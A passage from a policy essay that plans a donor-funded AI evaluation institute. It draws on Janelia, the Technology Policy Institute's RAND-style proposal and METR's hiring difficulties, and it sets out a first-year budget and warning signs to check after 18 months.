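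A donor can't found a government institute, but can supply one with tools. METR has released its evaluation platform, Hawk, and at least one government unit uses it. A government institute may also get much more money. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft American bill from June 2026 that would give CAISI $100 million a year, the same amount as the example institute gets. CAISI would license independent auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one. If the bill or a similar one passed, a private institute might do better as a licensed auditor than as a rival to CAISI.

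Transformer points out that companies currently have no obligation to act on what a government evaluator tells them. Governments also change the purpose of such bodies, as the United States did in June 2025 when it gave its AI Safety Institute a new name and mission.

### The Technology Policy Institute's proposal

That change of mission is one of the failures that led Wallsten (2026) to propose a new kind of institute in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*. It would be a freestanding body that studies how companies and governments compete over AI and whether particular rules would hold. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, says the US government "dismantled" its safety institute. That seems too strong, since the institute has run more than 40 evaluations under its new name, CAISI.

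Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1940s and 1950s. The body he proposes would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, 12 other permanent staff and 20 to 30 visitors a year, and would cost about $11.6 million annually. A $250 million endowment would provide $12.5 million a year at a 5% draw rate. He suggests that AI companies pay for it, on terms that give donors no board seats, no veto and no way to take the money back.

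Most of the design responds to problems elsewhere. The new institute would not be part of a university because Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, four years after a faculty there froze that institute's fundraising. It would not depend on ongoing company funding because, in Wallsten's view, industry-funded groups such as the Partnership on AI drift towards statements that everyone can accept. It would be far from any capital city so its scholars would not spend their time networking with officials.

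Wallsten gives several reasons why he might be wrong. Rules for AI can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and some controls may be impossible without controlling computing in general. Governments might do better to adapt existing institutions, such as aviation regulators, or to rely on several overlapping bodies. AI may not present a well-defined problem like the one nuclear strategists faced. He replies that most of these objections call for the analysis he proposes, and that $12 million a year is a small loss if the institute turns out to be unnecessary.

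The objection about existing institutions is much stronger against the example institute. Wallsten can answer that strategic research on AI governance barely exists, but METR, Apollo, AISI and others already evaluate models. His cost argument is also weaker for an institute that costs more than eight times as much. But an evaluator can define its problem. For example, whether a model can break into a test network is a clear question, even if nobody agrees on what to do about the answer.

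Wallsten's design would only partly protect the example institute, because some of its projects need companies' models. He says his scholars would need no proprietary models, just as nuclear strategists needed no uranium, and he allows only $300,000 a year for computing and data. That reasoning applies to the 60 people in the example institute who work on open models. For the other projects, a company that had paid for an irrevocable endowment couldn't take the money back after a critical report, but it could refuse to share its next model.

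A permanent endowment would also be very expensive for the example institute, which would need $2 billion to draw $100 million a year at 5%. A trust that paid the same amount at the start of each year and ran out after ten years would need about $810 million if it earned 5% a year. A ten-year trust also suits an institute that may need to close. Wallsten wants his organization to be easy to wind down, which is awkward for trustees of a permanent endowment. His closest precedent, the Santa Fe Institute, hoped for a $300 million endowment and now runs on $9 million to $11 million a year, with recurring deficits.

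His advice to be independent of universities and donors applies fully to the example institute. The institute could be far from officials with little harm, but being far from developers would make embedded work and hiring harder.

### Would a campus add researchers?

Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent. Business Standard's September 2026 account of the interview says that METR had around 35 employees at the time, advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and has since secured the $71 million. METR announced that sum on 14 August, so the interview probably took place before September.

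METR's other statements are less gloomy. Its progress report for March to June mentions "strong interest from candidates" and excellent new researchers, some from top PhD programmes. In her undated post, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting "to some degree", because AI companies were offering so much. These statements can all be true if many people apply, few meet METR's standard, and those few have better-paid offers. METR also had to please donors with the progress report, so the interview is probably the better guide to how hard hiring is.

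Higher pay would only partly solve the problem. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job-board copy of a METR advertisement, gives a range of $285,548 to $503,116, far above academic pay. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim puts median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000. He notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, and that several well-known academics have recently joined developers. But he suspects that access attracts them even more than money, because they want to see the most advanced systems from the inside. The example institute could pay more than a university and, with embedded teams, could also offer better access.

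An institute that opened quickly at full size would have to hire many people away from groups like METR. Its evaluation half would have 75 people. Even if only half of them came from existing evaluators, that would be more people than METR employed when Barnes gave the interview.

A donor can estimate how much the institute would add to the field. Suppose 90 of its 150 staff come from other AI safety groups, and better facilities make them 20% more productive. The field gains 60 new people plus the equivalent of 18 more (90 × 0.2), or 78. Each of those 78 costs about $1.3 million a year, nearly twice the budget's $667,000 per employee. The estimate leaves out the harm to the groups the 90 came from, which might lose the only person who understood a test suite.

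Wallsten defends concentration by arguing that a new field needs a critical mass before it can spread out. That argument is more convincing for his subject than for evaluation, which already has several working teams. A campus could still add researchers by hiring people who would otherwise work on making models more capable, or by training people from other fields. METR, for example, recruited a senior economist, Tom Cunningham, from OpenAI. Just as Janelia's GCaMP team relied on protein engineers, an evaluation team could hire security testers, statisticians and exam designers. These hires would need time to learn the field, which is a good reason to grow slowly.

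### Janelia's features one by one

The example institute should keep Janelia's internal funding, because researchers who have to write grant applications can't put all their other work aside when a developer offers six days with a new model. It should drop the ban on outside grants so that staff can move more easily when a project ends.

Small groups suit interpretability research. A group of five can try an odd idea, compare it with a simple probe and abandon it without much loss. Evaluation needs larger teams with a manager, because they have to run the attacks, read the failures and repair the tests before their access ends. The institute should therefore keep small groups, of about five, for exploratory work but use teams of about 15 for evaluation.

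Project teams are the feature of a biology campus most worth keeping. Interpretability researchers often write code that works on one model for one paper, but other people need software that works on many models. Engineers who turn a method into such software should have the same standing and pay as the researchers who invented the method, or they will leave for an AI developer.

The shared facilities have to change. The institute still needs expert staff shared by every project, but they would run processors and test computers instead of breeding flies. The facilities should also include a small office of lawyers and security staff who negotiate access to developers' models and make sure researchers follow the terms. Without this office, each team would have to work out for itself what it may say about a developer's model.

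The institute should copy Janelia's freedom from university duties but not its isolation from academic life. Its evaluators need outside critics, particularly when a developer has redacted the evidence, and its staff need reputations that other employers recognise. Wallsten's visitors, who would stay for three to six months, are a good example to follow. They could teach the staff new methods and take the institute's tools home, provided they worked only on open models.

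The institute should not build its own site. Janelia's building cost $500 million, equal to five years of the example institute's budget, and the AI institute has no flies or microscopes to house. People still benefit from working near one another. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's office in a Berkeley coworking space shared by several AI safety groups, including the AI Futures Project one floor above. The institute could rent similar space, add locked rooms for confidential projects, and move people to a developer's office when a study requires it.

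### A budget for the first year

These choices lead to a freestanding institute with a ten-year trust, rented offices and some embedded staff. It should hire gradually rather than take on 150 people at once. If it opens with ten people and hires steadily until it has 60 at the end of its first year, it will average 35 over the year. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | First year | At full size |
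|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12.3 | 52.5 |
| Compute | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Security | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Legal work | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Premises | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Outside experts | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Grants to other evaluators | 20.0 | 0 |
| Training | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Reserve | 37.1 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The staff line is based on an average of $350,000 a person. At full size, that would cover 100 researchers and engineers with an average salary of $325,000 and 50 other staff with an average of $225,000, plus 20% for benefits. The $325,000 average is towards the bottom of METR's advertised range. If the institute had to pay researchers and engineers the midpoint, about $394,000, staff costs at full size would rise by $8.3 million a year, more than the reserve in that column.

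The first-year compute budget covers ten owned servers, about half the planned rental and model usage, and a small margin. The security budget pays for a separate network for confidential work, constant monitoring and outside testers who try to break in, but not for holding a developer's weights. Security salaries are in the staff budget. METR's experience with attackers this year suggests a new institute should have these defences before it signs its first agreement.

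The legal budget buys 2,000 hours from outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour. This is expensive, but the institute has five access agreements to negotiate, and it needs the right to publish from the start. It also needs advice on which staff may use which models if the government restricts foreign nationals again.

The $20 million in grants lets the donor support evaluation while the institute is still small. Little of it should go to METR, which already has money it can't easily spend on hiring, unless METR can name people it would hire with more. Smaller evaluators may be able to use the money better. The institute should spread the grants over two or three years, so that recipients don't have to dismiss people when the institute's own payroll grows. The training money would pay 40 people from other fields $150,000 each to learn the work for a year, and the institute could hire the best of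 them.

More than a third of the first year's money goes into the reserve. A donor may dislike this, but an institute that had to spend all the money that year would probably hire staff away from METR by outbidding it. The $37.1 million reserve would fund the institute at full size for about four and a half months if the donor stopped paying, or cover a year's shortfall of that amount if salaries or rents rose.

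### Three warning signs after 18 months

Wallsten would revise or abandon his institute if, after five years, it had not demonstrably informed a single decision. An evaluation institute has to make that judgment sooner, because its original tests would be long out of date after five years. Eighteen months is enough time for four reviews of a test suite and at least one attempt to test a model before its release. The donor should set the thresholds for revising or abandoning the institute before it opens.

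If more than half the researchers had come directly from other AI safety groups, that would be a sign of failure, because the institute would be moving existing talent around at great expense. It should then stop recruiting from those groups for a while and spend more on training, even if that delays its growth.

Another would be that the evaluation teams had not completed any test of an unreleased model in time for the developer to act on the results. Bad luck might explain one missed release, but not 18 months without a useful test. The institute should then stop expanding its evaluation half and either move the evaluation staff to open models or lend them to a group that already has access to unreleased ones.

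The institute should also worry if nobody outside it has used its software or repeated any of its results. Janelia could count the flies, dyes and plasmids it sent out, and an AI institute can count users and replications just as easily. Wallsten recommends that people with no stake in an institute's survival judge whether it is useful. They should also do this counting, because staff can always find a download figure that looks impressive. If the count is close to zero, the donor should cancel the next round of hiring and ask researchers elsewhere what they would have used instead.
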